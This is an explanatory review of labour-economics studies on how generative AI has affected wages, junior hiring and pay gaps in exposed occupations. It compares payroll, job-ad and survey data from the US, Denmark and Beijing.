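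A company can cut jobs while building up its AI staff. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May. It also cancelled 6,000 vacancies, according to Collie, and was considering moving another 7,000 employees into AI-related roles, according to TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026). Such a company employs fewer people, but a larger proportion of them are specialists. If the specialists earn more than the people who leave, average pay at the company rises even as its share of jobs falls.

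Collie expects ordinary businesses to make up for the lost jobs eventually, but thinks the cuts will outpace the hiring for a few quarters. Replacing the 8,000 jobs Meta cut in May would take 4,000 consultancies like Collie's, each hiring two developers.

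## What has generative AI done so far to pay and employment in exposed jobs?

Total employment in American jobs exposed to generative AI has held up since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties. Changes in pay are less clear. Of two large studies published in August 2026, one finds that starting pay in the most exposed jobs has fallen by about a tenth relative to the least exposed, while the other finds hardly any difference.

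### A study that finds lower pay

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, studied industries that rely heavily on knowledge work, such as information, finance and professional services. They scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that language models can do or speed up, and checked whether pay after 2022 grew more slowly in high-scoring occupations than in others in the same industry. In banking, for example, this means comparing financial analysts with security guards. A bad year for lending affects both, so the comparison removes its effect.

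The median hourly wages for each occupation and industry from 2018 to 2025 come from a government survey of employers. Data from Revelio Labs, which gathers online CVs and job advertisements, run to June 2026 and allow comparisons between jobs at the same firm. The table compares occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th.

| Outcome | Period | Most exposed relative to least exposed |
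|---|---|---|
| Median wage of all workers | 2025 | Down 4.9% |
| Pay in job advertisements | 2026 | Down 8.7% |
| Starting pay | 2026 | Down 10.8% |
| Employment | 2023–2025 | No clear change |
| Workers moving straight to another job each year | 2023–2026 | Down 2.8 points |
| Workers leaving without soon finding another job | 2023–2026 | No clear change |

These are all relative changes, so they don't show that anyone took a pay cut. The size of the fall in median wages depends on how the study weights occupations. Azar and colleagues give extra weight to occupations whose exposure is unusual for their type, which makes the exposed and less exposed groups more alike. The fall averages 4.6 per cent over 2023 to 2025 with those weights, but only about 1.3 per cent without them for the same difference in exposure. The result for starting pay also shrinks by more than half if every combination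 of firm, occupation and city counts equally.

By 2026, starting pay in the most exposed junior positions had fallen by 7.5 per cent relative to the least exposed, compared with 3.2 per cent in mid-level positions and no clear change in senior ones. The largest estimated fall was among junior workers over 40, so the effect isn't limited to new graduates.

People who listed generative AI skills on their profiles had starting pay 8 to 9 per cent higher than similar colleagues who didn't. But starting pay fell in the jobs where those skills became more common.

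### Have employers gained power over pay?

Changing employer is one of the main ways to get a raise. After ChatGPT came out, the share of workers who changed employer each year fell by more than a quarter in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed. Azar and colleagues suggest that these workers now have fewer good offers elsewhere, which gives their employers more power to hold down pay, known as monopsony power.

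To test this, they measured how strongly a firm's pay affects its workers' chances of leaving. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, paying 1 per cent more reduced departures by about 5.2 per cent before ChatGPT, but by only 2.9 per cent afterwards. A standard formula turns this into a gap between what a worker adds to revenue and what the firm pays:

(R − w) / w = 1 / (2 × q)

R is the revenue the worker adds, w is the wage and q is the percentage fall in departures when pay rises by 1 per cent. For a worker who adds $100,000 of revenue, the formula gives a wage of about $91,200 before ChatGPT and $85,500 afterwards. The calculation assumes that firms use all their power over wages, and Azar and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

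Weaker demand for exposed workers would also reduce job offers, so these results don't show that monopsony power was the original cause. The most exposed workers started from an unusually strong position. Even after ChatGPT's release, their departures respond more to pay than those of the least exposed workers did before it.

### A study that finds fewer young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The paper divides occupations into fifths by exposure, using the same kind of score as Azar and colleagues, and compares employment in each age group.

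Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell because employers hired fewer of them. Those already in these jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. The fall was largest in occupations where people use the AI model Claude to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work, young workers' employment shows no similar decline, and employment of workers over 40 has grown slightly faster than in other occupations.

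A 19 per cent shortfall among people aged 22 to 25 is compatible with the finding that total employment did not change. They make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so the shortfall would reduce total employment by less than 2 per cent. The employment results are fairly consistent, but they give little support to the idea that cheaper knowledge work is already creating many more jobs.

Studies disagree about the effect on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in the growth of base pay between more and less exposed jobs at any age. Hiring fewer low-paid beginners raises a firm's average pay, so they also looked separately at people who stayed with their employer and at new hires. Those who stayed got slightly smaller raises in more exposed jobs. Starting pay showed no obvious relationship with exposure among young new hires, but it rose a little faster in exposed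 jobs among older ones.

### Can the two results on pay be reconciled?

Starting pay should change before average pay does. If a fifth of a firm's staff are new each year and the firm cuts starting pay by 10 per cent, its average pay falls by only 2 per cent in the first year. This may explain why Azar and colleagues found a larger fall in pay for new positions than for all workers. It can't explain why their results differ from those of the payroll study, which also examined new hires.

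Part of the explanation may be that the studies measure pay differently. ADP records what firms pay. Revelio estimates starting pay from details such as job title, employer and location, using data from job advertisements, visa applications and workers' own reports. Those estimates could be wrong, but advertised pay, which Revelio doesn't estimate, fell too. Advertisements show a firm's initial offer, however, and candidates may negotiate for more.

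The samples also differ. ADP's overrepresents manufacturers and wholesalers, while Azar and colleagues studied only knowledge-intensive industries. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms, but this makes the difference in results harder to explain, because Azar and colleagues found the biggest falls in starting pay at large firms.

A more promising explanation is that the studies compare exposed workers with different people. Suppose a software company raises its programmers' pay by 5 per cent and its security guards' pay by 10 per cent, while a supermarket chain gives its shelf stackers 5 per cent. The programmers have fallen behind their colleagues at the same firm but kept up with less exposed workers overall, most of whom work in places like supermarkets. Azar and colleagues compare workers within firms, using the Revelio data, whereas the payroll study's pay figures pool all firms.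 Repeating the within-firm comparison with ADP's records on new hires would show how much of the disagreement this explains.

The payroll study measures base pay, so it would miss cuts to bonuses or stock. A modest relative fall in pay is plausible, but a fall of more than 10 per cent for new staff is hard to reconcile with the payroll records.

People who don't get an exposed job may lose more than those who do. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, groups new graduates by the subject they studied, so it includes those who end up in other fields. In the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. If 100 computer science graduates could each have earned $85,000 as programmers, but 10 took jobs paying $45,000 instead, the group's average earnings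 would be nearly 5 per cent lower with no change in programmers' pay.

### Does pay fall where experience counts for little?

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, published by the investment firm Apollo in July 2026, Edlich and Slok (2026) estimated that average real pay in highly exposed occupations after 2022 was about 6.7 per cent lower than if it had moved in line with pay elsewhere. This resembles the fall in median wages. They used the same government survey as Azar and colleagues, but scored occupations by how much of their work people had been observed doing with Claude. They found no clear effect on employment.

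This is an investor's study, and its result is fragile. Only 11 of its 321 occupations meet its threshold for high exposure, a score of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the fall shrinks to 1.9 per cent, and with 0.6 it is 1.7 per cent and no longer statistically significant. The study also compares 2023–2025 with the average of the previous eight years, so part of the gap may have opened before ChatGPT was released.

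Real pay also diverged among the 11 occupations between 2022 and 2024, falling by 6.1 per cent for computer programmers but rising by 2.6 per cent for customer service representatives, the largest group. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute argues that the sample is too small to be convincing, according to 凤凰网科技. He adds that if employers spend their savings from cheaper software on other workers, those workers' pay rises, and exposed workers appear to lose out by comparison even if their own pay hasn't changed.

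An average across all exposed jobs may hide gains in some and losses in others. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas), Davis finds no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 American occupations since autumn 2022. But a relationship appears once Davis accounts for the experience premium, which is how much more an occupation pays experienced workers than beginners. The table shows the change in annual wage growth associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

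| Experience premium | Change in annual wage growth |
|---|---|
| None | Down 0.28 points |
| 40% (the median occupation) | Down 0.05 points (not statistically significant) |
| High (90th percentile) | Up 0.2 points |

The premium is below 10 per cent for ticket agents and above 100 per cent for lawyers and credit analysts. Davis suggests that AI can replace textbook knowledge but complements what people learn on the job. This resembles the expertise model, in which the effect on pay depends on whether AI takes over the easy or the hard part of the work. The effects are small so far. A loss of 0.28 points a year adds up to less than 1 per cent over three years.

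Pay has risen quickly in some exposed industries. Since autumn 2022, average weekly wages in computer systems design have grown by 16.7 per cent before inflation, against 7.5 per cent nationally, while employment in the industry has fallen by 5 per cent. Losing junior staff would raise the average, but probably not by that much. If all the lost jobs had paid half the industry's average, losing them would have raised the average by only 2.6 per cent.

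### Do people who use AI earn more?

Most of these studies don't measure which workers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, lawyers and accountants, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The latest survey, in late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

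After ChatGPT's release, pay changed by almost the same amount for chatbot users and non-users. The results rule out an average effect on pay larger than 2 per cent in either direction, and even people who reported saving more than an hour a day saw no clear change in pay. Workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than people who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

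This comparison would miss a change that affected everyone in an occupation. If chatbots helped many newcomers get jobs in IT support, wages could fall equally for users and non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the 11 occupations' combined share of Danish working hours and earnings stayed at about 20 per cent. That makes a large fall across all of them unlikely, although one occupation could have lost while another gained.

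Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, especially to move into IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. People often change jobs because they've found a better-paid one, so chatbots may account for little of that gain. Too few users switched to affect users' average pay.

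Young workers' employment in exposed occupations has also fallen in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired young people at much the same rate as others. This weakens the case that AI caused the decline, unless firms without chatbots also cut hiring because they expected AI to improve.

An American survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, linked to official data, found small positive effects on wages and no decline in employment in exposed occupations, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 paper itself found that, among graduates starting work after ChatGPT came out, those whose courses covered more of the tasks that AI can do earned slightly more. But the extra pay that graduates received for entering an exposed occupation shrank by about 70 per cent. Those figures use Revelio's salary estimates,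 so they don't independently confirm the fall in starting pay.

### Did exposed jobs weaken before ChatGPT?

Frank and colleagues' main argument is that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. They measured the risk in each broad occupation by dividing the number of Americans claiming unemployment benefits by the number of workers, for every month from January 2015 to October 2025. Microsoft, which sells AI, partly funded the work through a gift.

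Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that young workers' employment was already following different trends in exposed and less exposed jobs before ChatGPT. In exposed jobs it boomed during the pandemic, then fell back relative to less exposed jobs. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, it had returned to roughly its 2018–2019 relative level, but it kept falling for more than three years afterwards. The relative decline since mid-2020 is about 30 percentage points. They attribute 13 of those points to the end of the boom, and the other 17 took employment below its 2018–2019 relative level.

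The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Recent graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues' figures would leave out much of a fall in entry-level hiring. The team also examined 10.6 million online profiles to cover graduates, and found that the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT was released. So something other than ChatGPT started the decline, but AI could still have made it last longer.

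In the study by Azar and colleagues, pay in more and less exposed jobs grew at similar rates from 2018 to 2022, and the gap opened only afterwards, which makes an earlier trend a less likely cause. But wages often respond slowly, so a job market that weakened in early 2022 could have held down pay in 2023 and 2024.

#### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. When Frank and colleagues allow higher rates to affect exposed occupations differently from other occupations, they no longer find an additional effect on unemployment after ChatGPT's release. But interest rates and AI use rose at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

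Azar and colleagues reply that higher rates should affect the whole firm, so rates can't easily explain why pay for exposed jobs fell behind pay for other jobs at the same employer. They also compare specialities within the same detailed occupation, and starting pay still fell more in the more exposed ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how strongly each occupation had responded to past changes in interest rates, and their result hardly changed. They acknowledge that this measure mostly reflects industries that make goods and may miss what happened to office jobs in 2022. Their better argument is that the shortfall in young workers kept growing after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

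#### Remote work and education

Many exposed jobs are also easy to do from home, and remote work may make firms less willing to train beginners. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. In the payroll data, the link mostly remains, even in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in the data. Controlling for remote work also makes little difference to the fall in starting pay.

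Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 18 percentage points lower than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that gap to 9 points. Part of the gap may therefore have other causes, such as the pandemic leaving graduates less well prepared, or demand for them weakening for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is also good at the kind of textbook knowledge that graduates bring, so this control may remove part of AI's real effect.

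The decline among young workers is also much larger in ADP's payroll records than in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The gaps were closer in professional, information and financial services, which include much of the knowledge work that the claim is about, at 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey.

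### How recent is the evidence?

The table lists the period that each dataset covers.

| Study | Data | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | American employer survey | 2018–2025, once a year |
| Azar and colleagues | American job advertisements and profiles | January 2018 – June 2026 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | American payrolls (main sample) | January 2021 – June 2026 |
| Edlich and Slok | American employer survey | 2015–2025, once a year |
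| Davis | American wages and employment | From autumn 2022, with no end month given |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish pay records | Up to December 2024 |
| Frank and colleagues | American unemployment claims | January 2015 – October 2025 |
| Frank and colleagues | American graduates' first jobs | Up to December 2024 |

At the pace Malo and colleagues calculated, the length of software task an AI agent can complete grew nearly 20-fold between the end of the Danish records and the end of the payroll data, and has more than doubled since. The Danish study is therefore good evidence about early chatbots but weak evidence about agents that can finish a day's programming by themselves.

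The American employer survey also shows changes late, because each annual figure combines about three years of responses. Its 2025 figures mostly cover the period before employers had capable agents.

### Do these averages point to two peaks?

Almost all these studies report a single pay figure for each occupation or group of similar workers, and a lower median in an occupation is not evidence that pay has split into two peaks.

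The results by seniority come closest to showing a split. In the Revelio sample, typical starting pay is about 2.8 times as high in senior positions as in junior ones. If pay falls by the estimated 7.5 per cent for juniors and 1.8 per cent for seniors, the ratio rises to nearly 3. That is a modest widening, and the estimate for seniors is so imprecise that their pay may not have changed. Mid-level staff earn about 1.7 times as much as juniors, which puts them in the range where a dip between two peaks would have to form.

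For the same difference in exposure, starting pay fell by about 6 per cent at firms with more than 250 employees and about 3 per cent at firms with fewer than 50. These results don't suggest that large employers protect exposed workers' pay. But the group of larger firms includes thousands of ordinary companies, so the largest technology firms could still be an exception.

The government's employer survey could support a better test, because it publishes the same pay percentiles for every occupation as for software developers. If AI is widening pay differences, the lower percentiles should fall in exposed occupations while the upper ones hold steady or rise. That pattern would show a wider spread of pay, but it wouldn't show whether there is a dip between two peaks.

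## Does AI narrow or widen the pay gap between people in the same job?

In most experiments, AI narrows the gap in output between people in the same job because weaker and newer workers gain most, but it may not narrow the gap in pay. Large firms that bought an AI coding assistant cut their hiring of junior programmers and kept hiring experienced ones, but the studies of those firms don't measure either group's pay.

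### Weaker workers gain most in experiments

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents at an American business software company. The company gave agents an AI tool at different times. The tool, based on an early language model called GPT-3, suggested replies that agents could edit or ignore during chats. With it, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 per cent more. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

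Agents also learned from the suggestions. When the tool broke down, those who had used it were still more productive than before they had it. If workers can learn with AI in two months what used to take six, employers have less reason to pay for experience.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a randomised trial in January and February 2024 with 5,940 customer service agents who had been in the job for less than a year. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that access to an AI assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9 per cent and raised customers' average rating by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The number of customers who came back with the same problem within three days stayed about the same. Agents with low ratings before the trial improved most, while the top fifth got lower ratings than before and had more customers come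 back. All the agents handled several chats at once, and the best agents spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant.

Early trials with programmers also suggest that AI helps less experienced workers more. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), developers were asked to write a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8 per cent faster. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combines three trials of Copilot with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Developers with access completed about 26 per cent more tasks, but the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more, according to MIT Sloan, which also notes that the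 companies designed and ran the trials.

In a 2023 online experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, ChatGPT helped people finish professional writing tasks faster, and weaker writers gained the most. Experiments with law students and management consultants had similar results. These trials of support, coding and writing all used tools from 2024 or earlier, which helped with one reply or a few lines of code at a time. An agent that completes a whole task could affect the gap differently.

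### Gaps can narrow and then widen

Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten experiments with AI, of which seven narrowed the gap between strong and weak workers. The other three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating, widened it. Their model explains how both can happen. Each job consists of two tasks, and a worker hands a task to AI only if the AI is better at it. For a programmer whose job is to design software and code it, output could be:

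Y = √(D × C)

D is a programmer's skill at design, and C is the programmer's skill at coding or the AI's coding skill, whichever is higher. Suppose a strong programmer has a skill of 9 at both tasks, a weak one has 4 at both, and AI can code but not design.

| AI's coding skill | Weak programmer's output | Strong programmer's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2.25 |
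| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 1.5 |

The gap between a weak and a strong programmer shrinks until AI codes as well as the strong one. After that, both use AI to code, and better AI adds more to the output of whichever programmer is better at design. An experiment with a 2023 model may therefore have measured only the narrowing.

Benzell and Myers measure the gap as a difference, but pay comparisons usually use ratios, and in this example the ratio never rises again. If good code were less able to make up for poor design, the ratio would also start to rise once AI overtook the strong programmer, though it would stay below its original 2.25. So strong and weak programmers can end up closer in percentage terms than they began, even when the difference between them widens.

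The result also depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks. If the programmer with lower output is the better coder, AI that codes removes their one advantage and the gap widens from the start. Benzell and Myers use Americans' scores on the SAT, a university entrance test, to measure how closely skills are related. The correlation between maths and verbal scores is 0.61 overall but only about 0.3 to 0.5 in legal services and the information sector, so AI may narrow gaps less reliably in law and software than elsewhere.

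### From output to pay

Workers with the same access to AI differ in how much they use it. In the Alibaba trial, 17.9 per cent of agents with access never used the assistant, while 6.2 per cent used it in every chat. Agents with lower ratings and less experience used it more, which narrows the gap further. But uneven use can also create gaps between people who were equally productive before.

Gains may also be smaller outside trials. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI wrote about 30 per cent of American developers' code by the end of 2024, but that it increased the amount of code they contributed by only 2.4 per cent, which is a cautious estimate. AI's share of code was between 12 and 24 per cent in Germany, France, India, Russia and China. Less experienced programmers again used AI more.

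The larger problem is that experiments hold the workforce fixed. Suppose a team has ten juniors who each resolve 60 problems a week and ten seniors who each resolve 100. AI raises each junior's output by 30 per cent to 78, so the gap between a junior and a senior narrows from 40 problems to 22. But if customers still bring 1,600 problems a week, the seniors and eight of the juniors can handle them all, and the team no longer needs the other two.

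Those who keep their jobs may not get a raise either. If AI lets people with no experience resolve 78 problems a week, the firm can recruit from a larger pool and pay less, as in Autor and Thompson's account of lost expertise. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond say their data don't show wages, demand for labour or the skills of the people the firm hired. They write that firms might respond by hiring more beginners or by developing AI that replaces them.

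### Hiring at firms that bought Copilot

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides the best evidence on how firms have responded. It follows 5,414 multinational firms that together employ 38 per cent of American programmers, using GitHub's sales records and staff data from Revelio Labs. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

Simply comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't would be misleading, because the buyers had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed sharply in 2022, before Copilot for businesses came out in January 2023. Depending on the measure, the comparison suggests that Copilot either cut technical hiring by 10 per cent or raised technical employment by 7 per cent.

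Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates of contract reviews. All the firms already paid for GitHub's platform for storing and managing code. Each had a scheduled review at which its lawyers, security staff and buyers met GitHub's sales team, which made it easy to add Copilot then. GitHub had set the dates before Copilot went on sale, so the timing of a firm's review should be unrelated to its hiring plans. Compared with firms still waiting for their review, firms a year past theirs were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot and were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month.

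If the reviews led only one firm in five to adopt Copilot, the whole decline must come from those firms, and their hiring must have fallen much further than the average. This implies that Copilot reduced their technical hiring by about 29 per cent a quarter. The estimate is wrong if the reviews affected hiring in some other way, but earlier reviews had no effect on technical hiring, and the later ones did not affect the hiring of accountants.

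The figure of 29 per cent is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a fall of 61 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent. The 7.6 per cent fall after a review is statistically significant, so the evidence that hiring fell is stronger than the evidence for the size of the fall.

The table shows Raymond and Dillon's estimates for technical hiring. Coding-heavy roles are software, application, data and quality-assurance engineers.

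| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Technical hires per firm each quarter | 55 | 39 |
| Share of junior hires who enter coding-heavy roles | 72% | 52% |
| Junior share of hires in coding-heavy roles | 57% | 45% |
| Junior share of hires in other technical roles | 54% | 68% |

Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent. Hiring did not fall similarly for juniors in roles with less coding, such as systems and infrastructure engineering, so firms weren't avoiding beginners in general. Raymond and Dillon suggest that a junior programmer's work is easier to hand to AI because it consists of well-defined pieces of code, whereas experienced engineers also design systems and coordinate teams.

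The number of experienced software engineers the firms hired did not clearly change. The central estimate is a fall of about 15 per cent, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. However, the firms became choosier. In the second half of the year after a review, new experienced engineers were on average 1.3 years further past their first degree, and the share with a postgraduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher. External recruitment to these positions fell by about 13 per cent, while firms filled about as many as before from their own staff. These firms sought more experience, whereas in the support experiment AI made up for a lack of it.

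Firms did not lay off more people, and their technical headcount showed no clear change within a year. The fall in hiring could still be real, because it would change headcount little in that time. The average firm has 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month, so hiring 7.6 per cent fewer for a year would shrink the group by only 2 per cent. At a firm that adopted Copilot because of its review, the loss of 16 hires a quarter would amount to about 2 per cent of technical staff every quarter, or about 8 per cent over a year.

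Technical hiring at these firms fell by 29 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute between a tenth and a half of that fall to Copilot, depending on how many adopters they assume responded as strongly as those whose reviews prompted them to buy it.

#### Tools up to mid-2025

The staff data end in June 2025. Until then, Copilot mostly completed code as people typed and answered questions about code, and it had little competition among large companies. Business versions of Claude Code and Cursor, which can carry out longer tasks, came out in August and October 2025. The main estimates cover the year after reviews held in 2023, so they mostly describe the tools of 2023 and 2024.

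More capable agents could take over some of the experienced engineers' work too. Or firms may have cut junior hiring because they expected more from AI than it delivered, and may start hiring more juniors again. If they don't, they could run short of experienced engineers in a few years, which would raise the pay of those who remain.

### Which tasks do juniors lose?

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found a similar pattern across the American economy. They used Revelio's data on about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. The 3.7 per cent of firms that had done so by March 2025 had 16 per cent of the jobs.

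Junior employment at firms that adopted AI moved in parallel with that at other firms until the end of 2022. Six quarters later, it was about 9 per cent lower at adopters than if it had kept pace with other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing on its earlier trend. The gap in junior employment arose mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. Juniors already working there became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

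The decline began in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised much work around it, which raises doubts about the cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring in anticipation of what AI would soon do. Advertisements also miss some AI use, and adopters may differ from other firms in ways that affected hiring after 2022. Raymond and Dillon's method accounts better for such differences, and the two studies agree about juniors, though both rely on Revelio's data.

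Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared the tasks in job advertisements before and after ChatGPT's release. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became rarer in advertisements for junior jobs, but not in those for senior ones. They found no sign that tasks once typical of senior jobs were moving into junior ones.

That last finding is evidence against the idea that AI will let a large low-paid group take over expert work. Up to early 2025, firms that adopted AI seem to have given junior staff less to do without giving them senior staff's work instead.

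### How much extra do AI skills pay?

The clearest figure comes from Azar and colleagues, who found a premium of 8 to 9 per cent in starting pay for AI skills. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 IMF study also finds that AI skills raise pay, and links them to a 3.6 per cent fall in entry-level hiring. Some of the premium may go to people who would have earned more anyway, because ambitious workers learn new tools early and let employers know.

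A premium of 9 per cent is much too small to produce a second peak. For entry-level engineers whose pay averages $105,000 with a standard deviation of $25,000, it comes to about $9,500, or 0.4 standard deviations. Separate peaks need a gap of two standard deviations, so even if half of the engineers had the skills, the premium would have to be nearly 50 per cent.

The specialists who build AI models earn far more, but they are a small group with a different job. Ordinary skill with AI tools is easy to acquire, so the extra pay for it may shrink as more people learn it.

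### Pressure on the most educated in Beijing

A study by He and colleagues examined about 5 million job advertisements in Beijing from 2018 to 2024. They measured each neighbourhood's exposure to AI by how much of the work advertised there AI could do, then compared advertised pay before and after ChatGPT's release. Where exposure in 2018 was one standard deviation higher, advertised pay in 2023 and 2024 was about 14 per cent lower than if it had moved in line with pay elsewhere. The estimated fall was larger in 2023 than in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant.

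Exposure to AI was associated with higher pay in neighbourhoods where employers asked for little education, and with lower pay where they asked for the most. The researchers conclude that AI lets less educated people do work that used to require a degree, while more graduates compete for the work that remains. This would narrow pay gaps by lowering pay at the top, whereas under the two-peak claim a highly paid group would pull further ahead.

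The evidence for that conclusion is weak. He and colleagues tested whether pay fell more after ChatGPT's release where employers wanted more education, and the result was not statistically significant. The regression behind the pattern also implies that, at average exposure, one standard deviation more schooling roughly triples a neighbourhood's advertised pay, which is hard to believe. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods had been falling since 2021, when the Chinese government was tightening its regulation of technology companies. He and colleagues adjust for that only through each neighbourhood's share of software and IT jobs. Because they compare neighbourhoods, a change in the mix of jobs on offer could also look like a change in pay for the same job.

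### Seniority, AI skill or employer?

The evidence of a division is strongest between junior and senior workers, but the division is mainly in who gets hired. Under the two-peak claim, the low-paid group grows. At the firms in these two studies, the lowest-paid group is shrinking or growing more slowly than the rest, which raises median pay. The payroll records of young workers show the same pattern, and Azar and colleagues found only a modest fall in juniors' starting pay. Almost every employer also pays seniors more than juniors, so a wider gap between them would not concentrate high pay at a few large technology firms.

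For the upper peak to be at a few large technology firms, pay must differ more between employers, and the hiring studies suggest one way this could begin. Suppose large firms pay new junior programmers $90,000 and experienced ones $180,000. If the junior share of their hires falls from 57 to 45 per cent, their average starting salary rises by about 8 per cent, even though neither group's pay has changed. If the juniors they turn away find work at smaller, lower-paying firms, pay differences between employers grow too. Sorting of this kind was already widening pay differences between American firms before generative AI.

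Nobody has shown that this is happening. Raymond and Dillon note that the juniors could join smaller firms, move into other technical jobs such as systems engineering, or find nothing comparable, but their data don't cover what happened to them. In the study of Ramp's customers, the small firms that spent most on AI hired more beginners and paid better than average.

Even if the sorting is real, it is spread across many employers. Raymond and Dillon's 5,414 firms have 8,284 employees on average. Only a quarter of the firms are in information technology, and another 13 per cent are banks and other financial companies. An upper group drawn from firms like these would work at thousands of companies. To test whether the largest technology firms differ, researchers would have to repeat the comparison for those firms alone, using each new hire's total compensation and records of where the rejected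 applicants went.
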